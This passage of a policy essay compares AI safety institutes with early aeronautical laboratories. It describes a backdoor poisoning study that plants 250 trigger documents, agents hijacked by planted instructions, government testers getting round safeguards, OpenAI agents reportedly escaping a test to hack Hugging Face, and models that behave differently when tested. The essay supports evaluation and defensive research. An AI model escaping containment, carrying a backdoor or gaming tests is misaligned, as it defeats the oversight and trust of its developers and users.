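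*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In 2023 officials asked companies for their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, so the officials settled for sending questions to models on the companies' own computers. In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because some researchers worried that a company able to see the tests could adjust its model to pass.

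Access also depended on the US government. In September 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. The administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

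Some British politicians already doubted the voluntary system. In July several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, later asked the government in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

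### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute started at the same time, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The administration hired a director for the American centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the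 administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Like the British institute, the centre tests models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release. Officials from other agencies could take part, sometimes in classified settings. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what standards the centre would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that it needed to publish what it was testing for, as well as whom it was testing with.

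CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how many it has published. At least four were public by the end of 2025. Two, done jointly with Britain, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and two covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even if CAISI published a few more in early 2026, most of the 40 remain private.

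The centre then stopped publishing reports on what leading models could do. The administration had reportedly told it to stop in June (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress started asking about the missing reports in August. By then NIST had also taken down its press release about the May agreements.

A separate system now covers models with advanced hacking abilities. An executive order of June 2026 directs national security agencies to develop a classified test and asks developers to give the government any model that exceeds the test's threshold. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch errors, because the director of the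 National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

The administration finalised the details in August, but *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that the framework was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had also refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, since attackers can learn from them, but developers outside the scheme cannot design a model to meet a standard they have not seen.

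### Six kinds of output

The institutes' work includes several products with quite different uses:

| Output | Example | What it helps a developer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Private test | British checks before a model's launch | What to fix in that model |
| Public evaluation | CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek | Which existing model to build on |
| Shared software | Britain's Inspect | How to run and record a test |
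| Testbed | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Where a model does badly on unfamiliar data |
| Guidance | British advice of October 2026 on gaps in evaluation | What to test, and when |
| Design experiment | Training models on filtered text | What to change before training |

Private tests have produced the clearest evidence that a developer changed something. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an American test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against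 biological misuse, some of which also led to changes.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a general way round its safeguards, and the company redesigned them instead of blocking only that attack.

The two companies chose what to disclose, so their accounts cannot show how often developers ignore findings. TIME found in January 2025 that the British institute, which had tested 16 models by then, often published neither its results nor what the companies had done about them. The institute cited security and intellectual property. The evidence in the public cases is fairly strong, because a flaw, a fix and a date are hard to explain away. But the benefit went mainly to one product. Other companies building agents learned that such attacks were possible but got no measurements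 of which protection works best.

Public evaluations reach more people. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions they came across during a task. A firm choosing a model for its agent can use that figure directly, but to fix the problem, DeepSeek's engineers would have needed to know which part of the training caused it.

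The AI Security Institute compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on a company's servers. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. When planning, network defenders can use this gap to estimate how long a new hacking ability takes to become available to everyone, though the estimate rests on a few models and on tasks that may be simpler than real attacks.

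Guidance is harder to judge. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the British institute's October 2026 advice on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models. A developer can act on advice like this without repeating the research behind it. No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it changed a system because of this document, which was still new at the end of the year.

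### Inspect and the NIST testbed

The British institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI systems, in May 2024. A tester supplies a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver determines how the model tackles each task, for example by answering at once or by using software tools over many steps. The scorer marks the result. Inspect then runs the test and records every exchange, so another laboratory can repeat the test with a different model and change nothing else.

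Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, companies and non-profits, which would make it cheaper for new testing firms to start up. Inspect is the institutes' most widely adopted product, and its adoption is easier to establish than the effect of any private report. But it is a testing tool, so a developer still has to decide which tasks are worth setting and what score is good enough.

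NIST's testbed supplies tasks as well. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched on 27 July 2026 with a first round planned for August. Organisations contribute non-public data and a useful task for it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and scores them all the same way. Keeping the data secret solves a common problem with public tests, where a model may have been trained on the questions and simply reproduce the answers.

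The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They should help a developer find where a model is weak, but they reveal little about whether it would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon.

The American centre also works with private testing firms. In October 2026 the company Scale released DualChem, a test of risks in chemistry and the first from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the test should help government agencies judge how risky a model is, so developers are not its main audience.

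### When institutes test the same model

Shared tools would matter less if institutes got the same results anyway. They often don't. The American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and both compared its hacking skills with those of older models:

| Institute | Tasks | o1's score | Best comparison model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% |
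| British | "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47, some private | 36% | 46% |

In the American test o1 was the better hacker by ten percentage points, and in the British test it was the worse by ten. Unlike the aeronautical laboratories that passed round one standard wing, the institutes had used different sets of tasks. Chance may also have played a part, since ten points on 40 tasks is a difference of only four tasks. If the 40 are a random sample of all the hacking tasks that someone might set, the standard error of the 45 per cent score is

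√(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points. A developer who read only one of the two results could have drawn too firm a conclusion about o1.

Larger joint tests take place through an international network. Its ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

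Singapore led one exercise in which members tested the same two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and similar subjects. Both people and an AI model marked the answers. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, by an amount that depended on the kind of harm. The AI marker's reliability also varied, so a low score in one language could mean that the model was less safe or that the marker was less accurate, and only human reviewers who spoke the language could tell which.

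Another exercise dealt with agents, which are harder to compare because they act over many steps. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and gave less attention to which model did best. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an agent has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent, but one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report

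1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. Both numbers are correct, and a developer can use them only if the laboratory also reports the number of attempts. Inspect's logs help with this, because they record the settings along with the score.

### Filtering what a model reads

A tester who can only prompt a finished model cannot find out how different training would have changed its behaviour. For that, researchers have to train several models that differ in one respect, which is expensive. The British institute has done this with other organisations, using models much smaller than frontier models.

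*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, examines whether developers can make an open model safer by removing text on dangerous subjects from its training data. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove these safeguards by training the model further. Most earlier safeguards failed after a few dozen steps of such training.

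The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A program first searched for words common in technical writing about biological threats, and let through any document with few or none of them. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. The researchers also tried a cruder version that removed every document the word search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

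They then trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained one model on unfiltered text for comparison. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

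The researchers then attacked their models by training them on text about the subjects that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. The filter made the knowledge much harder to restore, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and an attacker with enough suitable text and computing power could presumably still succeed.

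The other weakness was that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A developer who connects such a model to a search engine therefore needs another safeguard.

Developers of open models can use this research in their designs because it gives a procedure, its cost and a measured benefit. Its main limitation is that every model was the same size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains, so its resistance can't be predicted from these results. The method also suits biological threats better than hacking, because knowledge about biological threats is concentrated in a fairly small number of documents, while a model learns to hack partly from ordinary programming, which developers want it to learn.

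### Counting corrupted documents

A second study varied the size of the model. Companies train their models largely on text from the internet, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could plant documents that teach a model a hidden bad behavior. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text. If so, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

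Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from the British institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. To teach models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a particular phrase, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half or double that amount. They trained each combination three times with different random starting points, producing 72 models in all.

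With 100 documents the attack was unreliable. With 250 it worked on every size of model, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

| Parameters | Training text | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% |
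| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

If the attacker had needed the same share of the training data every time, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. When the researchers planted bad examples in the later training of existing models, the number of examples again mattered much more than their share.

Developers can use this result to avoid setting the wrong kind of limit on corrupted training text. If a company accepted its training text as long as corrupted material made up less than 0.001 per cent, it would allow about 1,500 planted documents of this length for the 13-billion-parameter model, six times as many as the attack needed. The rule would get weaker as models got larger. The company needs a limit on the number of such documents, or a way to remove the learned behaviour after training.

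The study does not show which way works best. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and it's unclear whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code only for certain users. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the 250-document figure to them requires extrapolation. Still, the result held over a twentyfold range of model sizes, which makes extrapolating from it much safer than extrapolating from a test of one model.

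Neither study seems to have led a frontier developer to announce a change in how it trains models. Some developers were already using similar methods. OpenAI, for example, had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text of gpt-oss, two open models that it released a few days before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. The paper added public measurements of how long the protection lasts under attack. O'Brien and colleagues also released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other developers can try their own attacks without paying for the training again.

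## How far does the comparison between the two kinds of institution hold?

The filtering and poisoning studies are the AI institutes' closest equivalent to the NACA's airfoil work. But two studies are far too few to make a catalogue, and AI differs from aeronautics in ways that could prevent the institutes from ever producing one.

Some writers have compared AI safety with aeronautics. In *Testbed evals*, Clymer likens certain AI tests to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers that let aerospace engineers measure parts of a rocket without launching it. For example, one team can deliberately train a model to misbehave, and another can check whether its tools for inspecting models find the fault. Clymer wants testers to ask "how effective are our tools?" as well as how safe a particular system is. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker on alignment,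 the effort to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions. Decker expects it to resemble aviation safety research, in which engineers fix small problems without a grand theory of crashes.

Decker's description fits accident investigation better than it fits the work at Langley or Göttingen. Patching had left the cowling programme stuck by 1933, and patching would never have produced Prandtl's formula for induced drag. Neither writer compares the AI institutes with the NACA or Farnborough, so the fuller comparison here is an inference from the two histories.

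### Equipment, neutrality and publication

The National Academies value wind tunnels partly because engineers can test components in them before assembling an aircraft. Few firms in the 1930s could have paid for tunnels like Langley's. Some AI tests also need special equipment. To examine a model's weights directly, testers have to host the model on their own computers, where a foreign government might try to steal it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged American centre, "CAISI+", with a highly secure cluster for this work. The cluster would need perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, and the whole centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up.

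But the balance of resources between government and industry has reversed since the 1930s. No aircraft firm could match the Full-Scale Tunnel, whereas the AI company xAI has a cluster of 200,000 chips. Public equipment would therefore help universities and small developers most. The largest companies would gain little from it except tests that use secret data, such as information about nuclear weapons.

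The need for neutral measurement supports the analogy better. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for relying entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. This overlooks the few evaluations that governments have published, but a firm choosing between models still has no neutral figures for most of the models. It also needs those figures in a common form, as the conflicting American and British results for OpenAI's o1 showed.

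AI companies also have little reason to publish research that helps their rivals. Consolidated could use Davis's wing section without knowing why it worked, and an AI company can patch a fault in its model without finding out which part of the training caused it. If it does find out, it may prefer to keep the answer secret. Companies sometimes publish such work anyway, as Anthropic did when it took part in the poisoning study. But they choose what to release, and a public institute could publish the failures too, as Langley did with its poor wing sections.

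### Testing a product and mapping a design

The early AI institutes mostly tested finished models. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that safety evaluations were central to the work in Britain, Japan and the United States. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* suggests that this is because governments want auditing schemes as quickly as possible, so they apply existing methods to existing models.

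Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares this with the manufacture of computer chips. Engineers who measure a wafer at each step can find out which step went wrong and still correct it, whereas a test of only the finished wafer shows just that it failed. Taylor, who helped set up the American institute and now runs an AI company, thinks in hindsight that the institute should have placed evaluation teams inside and alongside the leading developers, but it had neither the money nor the access.

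By measuring at each step, engineers could find where their own model went wrong, but not how a different design would have behaved. To find that out, an institute would have to train many models in a planned series, much as Langley tested wing shapes, and publish the results. The rest of the comparison depends on whether such results would apply to the models that companies build.

### Similarity and access

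Aeronautical engineers knew in principle when a model test applied to an aircraft. For a wing of a given shape at a given angle, lift depends on five things: the density and viscosity of the air, the speed of sound in it, and the speed and size of the wing. With lift itself, that makes six quantities, and their units combine only mass, length and time. Dimensional analysis, a standard method in physics, reduces six quantities in three units to 6 − 3 = 3 pure numbers:

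C_L = f(Re, M)

Here M is the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. A laboratory that matched two numbers could apply its coefficient to the aircraft, apart from complications like turbulence and rough surfaces. AI developers can't do the same, because their main quantities are counts of parameters, tokens and training examples, which are already pure numbers that the method can't reduce. Nobody has a complete list of the other things that matter, either.

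However, aeronautical laboratories often worked without full similarity. Farnborough's spinning models never matched the Reynolds numbers of real aircraft, but with an empirical correction they still gave designers useful warnings. AI researchers can likewise look for regularities, such as the one in the poisoning study that held over a twentyfold range of model sizes.

That reply is good for models near the tested range but weak for much more capable ones, which may do things that no small model does. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem to studying human medicine only on lab mice. Farnborough could spin a real aeroplane, find that its tests on scale models had given results that were too optimistic, and correct the method. AI researchers can't check a rule on a far more capable model until someone has built it, which may be too late for the most dangerous behaviours.

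The two kinds of institution also differ in their access to what they study. Langley could machine any wing section it wanted from duralumin. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that training a model on the industry's scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so an institute normally has to ask a company for one. But the NACA also borrowed engines from manufacturers and aircraft from the army, and institutes don't always need to ask. They can experiment on open models, which have recently trailed closed ones by only months on hacking tasks, or train small models from scratch. Dependence on developers therefore limits institutes' testing of new products much more than it limits their design studies.

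### How long results last, and who wants them

Manufacturers were still using the NACA 2412 more than fifty years after Langley measured it. According to Taylor, AI developers release new models about every six months, so a score for one model soon describes a product that few people use. The comparison is partly unfair, because the NACA's tests of particular products also dated quickly. Few designers can have needed the figures for the Sperry Messenger's wings by 1940. The relation between a wing's shape and its lift and drag remained useful, and the result about counting poisoned documents is a relation of that kind.

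Even so, a relation between training and behaviour is less secure than one between shape and lift. The properties of air do not change, so Langley's measurements of the 2412 stayed correct after better sections appeared. If companies adopt a new way of training, an old AI result may stop being true. An institute would have to repeat part of its work regularly to check whether its results still hold.

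Aircraft firms also wanted the NACA's results for commercial reasons, since lower drag meant higher speed or a smaller fuel bill. But an AI safeguard may slow a product down or make it refuse legitimate work. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that much alignment work is commercially valuable too, because customers want systems that do as they ask. It advises governments to support specifically the work that reduces accidents and misuse. This advice is sensible, but it directs public institutes towards the results that companies have least reason to adopt.

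Protection against spins could add weight and drag, and the British government wrote it into its design requirements instead of relying on firms to volunteer. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how American car safety improved after a 1966 law created a national testing agency. In 1985 the campaigner Ralph Nader claimed that programmes emphasising engineering safety had saved more than 150,000 lives, and he credited much of this to enforcement. Nader had campaigned for the law, so he was not a neutral judge of it. Still, good data and an obligation to use them worked together in both aviation and motoring, so voluntary AI institutes may need some outside pressure to have the same effect.

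Taylor would apply that pressure through purchasing. Federal agencies could require every AI system they buy to come with evidence from public tests, showing what the supplier checked, how, and with what uncertainty. A precedent is NIST's validation programme for cryptography, which has run since 1995 and which Taylor credits with building a market for trustworthy products. A purchasing rule would affect only companies that want to sell to the government, but most large developers do.

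### Secrecy and opponents

Some AI findings could help an attacker. The NACA also kept results confidential during the war, but an airfoil chart is useful mainly to someone with an aircraft factory, while anyone with a computer might use a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this issue decades ago. The algorithms protecting federal systems are public, NIST chose its newest ones in the open, and people trust them for that reason.

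This reply works for methods of protection. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, and developers should want safeguards that also stay secure when their design is known. The reply works less well for lists of successful attacks or for questions about making weapons. Test questions also become less useful once they are public. A sensible compromise would be to publish the training methods, the average scores and the uncertainty, and keep the most dangerous test material private. Outsiders would then have to trust the institute about the private material, as they do with NIST's testbed.

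A model, unlike a wing, may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a good result is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Publishing a wing section does not change how air flows round it, but attackers can read about a safeguard and look for a way past it. A figure for resistance to attack therefore needs a date and a description of how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguard.

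### A design study for AI agents

CAISI's test of DeepSeek's models suggests a good subject for a systematic study: how to stop agents from obeying malicious instructions that they come across during a task. A web page might contain planted text, for example, that tells an agent to send its user's files to a stranger. An institute could find out which kinds of training help by building a family of models, much as Langley tested a family of wings:

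| | Langley's airfoil family | A study of planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Amount of camber, its position, thickness | Share of training examples that contain a planted instruction, number of kinds of attack among them, size of the model |
| What stays fixed | Basic thickness form, size of the wing models, air pressure | Original models, total number of examples, length of training, tools, attempts allowed |
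| What the staff measure | Lift, drag, pitching moment | Obedience to planted instructions, success at ordinary tasks, refusal of legitimate instructions |
| What they repeat | One airfoil, about 25 times | Every combination, three times with different random starting points |
| What they publish | Coordinates and curves for all 78 sections | Training data, scores and finished models, including the bad ones |

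The staff would begin with open models of one family in four sizes, say 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters, and give each some further training. The share of training examples with a planted instruction could be 0, 1, 3 or 10 per cent, with 1, 4 or 16 kinds of attack among them. That makes ten recipes, because a share of zero includes no attacks. Training every recipe at every size three times would take 120 models. Like Langley, the institute could save work by leaving out some combinations. If it tried all ten recipes at 3 billion parameters and only four of them at each of the other sizes, it would need 66 models, slightly fewer than the 72 in the poisoning study.

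The cost would be modest. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at

6 × parameters × tokens

If each model trains on a further billion tokens, the 66 together need about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Each model in the *Deep Ignorance* study needed about 2.3 × 10²², so the whole family would take roughly 15 per cent of the computing that went into one of those. Testing would cost extra. With 400 attacks per model, a measured obedience rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of

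√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, small enough to tell it from a rate of 5 per cent. The three repeats would show how much of any difference came from chance in the training itself.

A developer could then look up how much usefulness each recipe gives up for safety and choose one without needing the institute to decide which was best. A company whose agent makes payments would probably give up more ordinary performance to reduce hijackings than one whose agent sorts photographs.

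The study could fail if behaviour changed abruptly between neighbouring recipes, because nobody could then interpolate. The models might also learn the wrong thing. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training sometimes favours a simple, less accurate solution over an accurate but complicated one, and that many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous results. For example, an agent might learn to ignore text that looks like the attacks in its training, but never learn whose instructions to follow. It would score very well until someone wrote an attack in a different style. The staff should therefore leave some kinds of attack out of the training and report the scores on those separately. They should also pay people to invent new kinds.

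The results may also not hold for larger models. To check this, the staff could use the three smaller sizes to predict the results for the largest models, and publish the prediction before training them. If the prediction failed, developers would know not to apply the results to bigger models. Success would support only a threefold extrapolation, and companies' models may be much larger and have a different training history. Repeating a few recipes on a second family of models would test whether the results hold for a different training history, as the Full-Scale Tunnel tested the variable-density tunnel's figures for thick wings.

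Even a successful study could, like Langley's catalogue, miss a better design that depended on a feature it did not vary. For example, a study that varied only an agent's training examples would not show that a separate program for checking the agent's actions worked better than any of those variations.

### Four rival institutions

None of the main proposals for new institutions has this kind of study as its central purpose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release, under a body that sets standards. The most concrete version came from DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, whose *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by the industry and polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Wallsten (2026),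 in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, prefers a small research institute like the RAND Corporation, whose staff worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists has published plans for both a national AI laboratory and CAISI+.

| Proposal | Size and money | Main products | What a developer could design with |
|---|---|---|---|
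| Standards body | Frontier companies pay | Test protocols, checks before release | A known standard to meet |
| RAND-like institute | About 14 scholars, $12 million a year | Theories of competition, studies of whether safety policies work | Very little directly |
| National AI laboratory | Tens of millions of dollars a year at first, perhaps $130 million later | Measurement methods, security research, advice on standards and exports | Possibly rules from experiments on small models |
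| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus the cost of setting up | Tests for dangerous abilities, emergency warnings, reliability research | Some research results and benchmarks |

Hassabis's standards body would probably have the best access to new models. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), companies would hand them over 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found serious risks. Thirty days is enough to strengthen a safeguard or delay a release, but by then it's late to change the main training. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that the body would also encourage frontier companies to publish technical details. Those details might help other designers more than the test would.

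Taylor objects that with industry funding, the measurement would take place inside the institutions being measured. Göttingen's unpublished Zeppelin tests are a warning that the results might not be published. Government oversight could reduce the danger, particularly if the rules required publication.

Wallsten's institute would study the behaviour of companies and states, so it would not need access to any company's models. Its scholars might find out whether a company's safety policy constrains it in practice, or establish the facts after an accident. These are useful questions, but an aerodynamic laboratory would be the wrong place to answer them. Wallsten also acknowledges RAND's failures, including its assumption that people behave rationally, which contributed to serious misjudgements in Vietnam.

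Wallsten argues against government institutes on the grounds that they are politically fragile, and says the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. "Dismantled" is too strong, since the renamed centre, CAISI, went on to complete dozens of evaluations. But the worry about fragility is fair, because its public reports stopped in 2026. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that CAISI has no statutory authorisation, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* calls on Congress to provide it. The NACA had statutory authorisation from the start, but Hoover still tried to end its independence.

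The proposed national laboratory looks most like Langley. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for the government, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a centre can pay more than the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers at least five times that limit. The proposal would let researchers publish, and it mentions building small models from scratch. It also quotes expert advice that sponsors should choose the objectives and leave the methods to the laboratory, which is roughly how Langley's engineers worked in practice.

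But the laboratory would also advise on export controls, and staff who help decide which techniques foreigners may have would sometimes be reluctant to publish a good one. CAISI+ would have a similar conflict, because 40 to 60 per cent of its staff would do technical research, including alignment and tests, while its director would also warn the President about urgent threats. Emergencies could crowd out a long series of training experiments, as routine spin tests crowded out research at Farnborough. Both the laboratory and CAISI+ would need a separate budget for design studies.

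An older proposal, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), came closer to providing one. It called for permanent AI laboratories, each with about $100 million a year for research over several decades. Each would have roughly 50 permanent researchers, 50 visiting researchers, 100 to 200 engineers, and about 100 specialists in other fields and support staff. The engineers matter as much as the researchers for a project like the airfoil family, which took ten months of careful, repetitive measurement after somebody had the idea.
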